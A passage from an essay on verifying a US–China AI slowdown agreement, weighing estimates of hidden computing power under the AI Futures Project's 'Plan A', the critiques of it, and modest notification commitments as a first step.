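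The terms also affect one another. Better detection can deter cheating and so reduce v, but the extra access may expose more secrets and increase c. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely for a real rival. They are mainly useful for finding out whether officials disagree about the sensors, the rival's intentions or the danger of having no agreement.

### How much computing power could AI 2040 miss?

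The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes in detail a plan to which the rule can apply. Under this recommended path, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They slow algorithmic progress, let computing power grow under close monitoring, and require companies to publish most of their research.

The project estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The low end is the project's most optimistic figure for hidden computing power. The estimate, as a reader quotes it in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently.

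The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5% of the world total, which implies a total of about 300 million. At the speed assumed earlier, 1.5 million H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. Even a project with 0.1% of the total would need only about an hour. Plan A could not reliably enforce the running example's threshold against such a project. The plan's safety depends on keeping hidden projects far behind the monitored ones, which at the median would have about 200 times as much computing power.

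Past smuggling suggests that these amounts are plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. But those smugglers had to evade only American export controls, and their customers did not have to hide the chips from international inspectors.

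A hidden project would also benefit from the research that Plan A makes public. The same co-author estimates that full publication would let a hidden project use 38% of the monitored world's progress, compared with 7% if researchers worked in near-total isolation. Publishing the research would help outsiders judge safety, but it would also make each hidden chip more dangerous.

### Whether those odds justify signing

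The co-author estimates a chance of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. Another co-author estimates a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 60%.

The co-author thinks having no slowdown would be worse than accepting these odds. The co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future if the parties carry out Plan A well for ten years, and 20% with no slowdown. If the 95% applies only when the deal holds, and every failure rules out a great future, Plan A would give a 38% chance (40% of 95%), still almost twice as high as without a slowdown. For a cruder slowdown that simply caps computing power, the co-author's estimate is 50%. With the same 60% chance of failure, that would fall to 20%, the same as with no slowdown.

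The answer changes for people who are more optimistic about a world without a deal. The table uses the same 95% and the same assumption that every failure is ruinous.

| Chance of a great future without a deal | Highest acceptable chance that the deal fails |
|---|---|
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 5% |

Two people can therefore agree on how much computing power China could hide and still disagree about signing. Scher and colleagues belong near the top of this table because they believe that current training methods do not produce AI systems that humanity could trust with great power. Someone near the bottom would demand very strong verification, or might oppose any limit. As in the nuclear debates, people who argue about detection rates may really be disagreeing about how dangerous it is to have no agreement.

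### What the critics of Plan A say

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A failed, the world could be worse off than if there had been no deal. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster once the limits were gone. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040, so a verifier that needed several days to detect a violation would be too late.

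Plan A proposes putting each side's data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that the injured side would destroy them. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American ones, China would lose its own in return, and the United States might already have copied its improved model elsewhere.

Forethought prefers to start by freezing the growth of computing power while allowing slow progress in software. If this proved wrong, governments could permit more chips later, whereas reversing Plan A would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, so allowing software progress might help hidden projects. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer, but reversibility is a good reason to start with a freeze.

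Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that verification cannot create a bargain. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which may be what makes it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a large American lead could be just as unacceptable in Beijing. Similarly, better inspections would not have removed Pakistan's objection to the fissile material ban. Friedman also notes that many of the monitoring systems do not exist yet, though the scenario has them working worldwide within about three years.

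Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying data centres. Radar can detect an incoming missile, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A member of the Plan A team replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited proposals for a better deal. A government would need such a procedure before signing, because the threat to destroy data centres is only useful if both sides know what would trigger it.

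### Starting with commitments that need less proof

Two governments that cannot verify a limit on AI can still agree on less demanding measures. Friedman suggests that they notify each other of certain activities, allow managed visits to declared civilian data centres, test for particular catastrophic abilities and keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Concessions should be reversible, and either side should be able to withdraw after a notice period.

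These commitments need different amounts of proof. A crisis hotline needs almost none, because each side can see whether the other answers. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is very hard to check, but neither government gains much by handing that control to a machine. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons to face severe political obstacles, so such rules would be a poor place to start.

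The running example is a notification agreement, so if China hides a run, Washington loses a warning but keeps the right to train a similar model. A missed violation therefore does less harm than it would under a cap, and Washington can accept a higher miss rate. It should still keep preparing for runs it has not heard about, or the agreement could create the false sense of security that DeSutter warns about.

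A modest agreement can also let the two sides test their procedures for counting chips and protecting secrets at a few data centres. They could then use the measured error rates to decide whether to accept a cap. Harack argues that early research and policy work can make later agreements easier by reducing their costs and the security concerns they raise.

The danger is that no further agreement follows the first. Burr and Montford argue that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers continue their arms race by making underground tests routine. It took another 33 years for countries to sign a complete test ban, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Governments may have much less time to limit AI. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall by a factor of more than 200 in five years, and hidden clusters that are harmless today will become dangerous.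 A notification agreement should therefore set a date to review its error rates and decide whether to add limits, early enough that the clusters that matter are still large enough to find.
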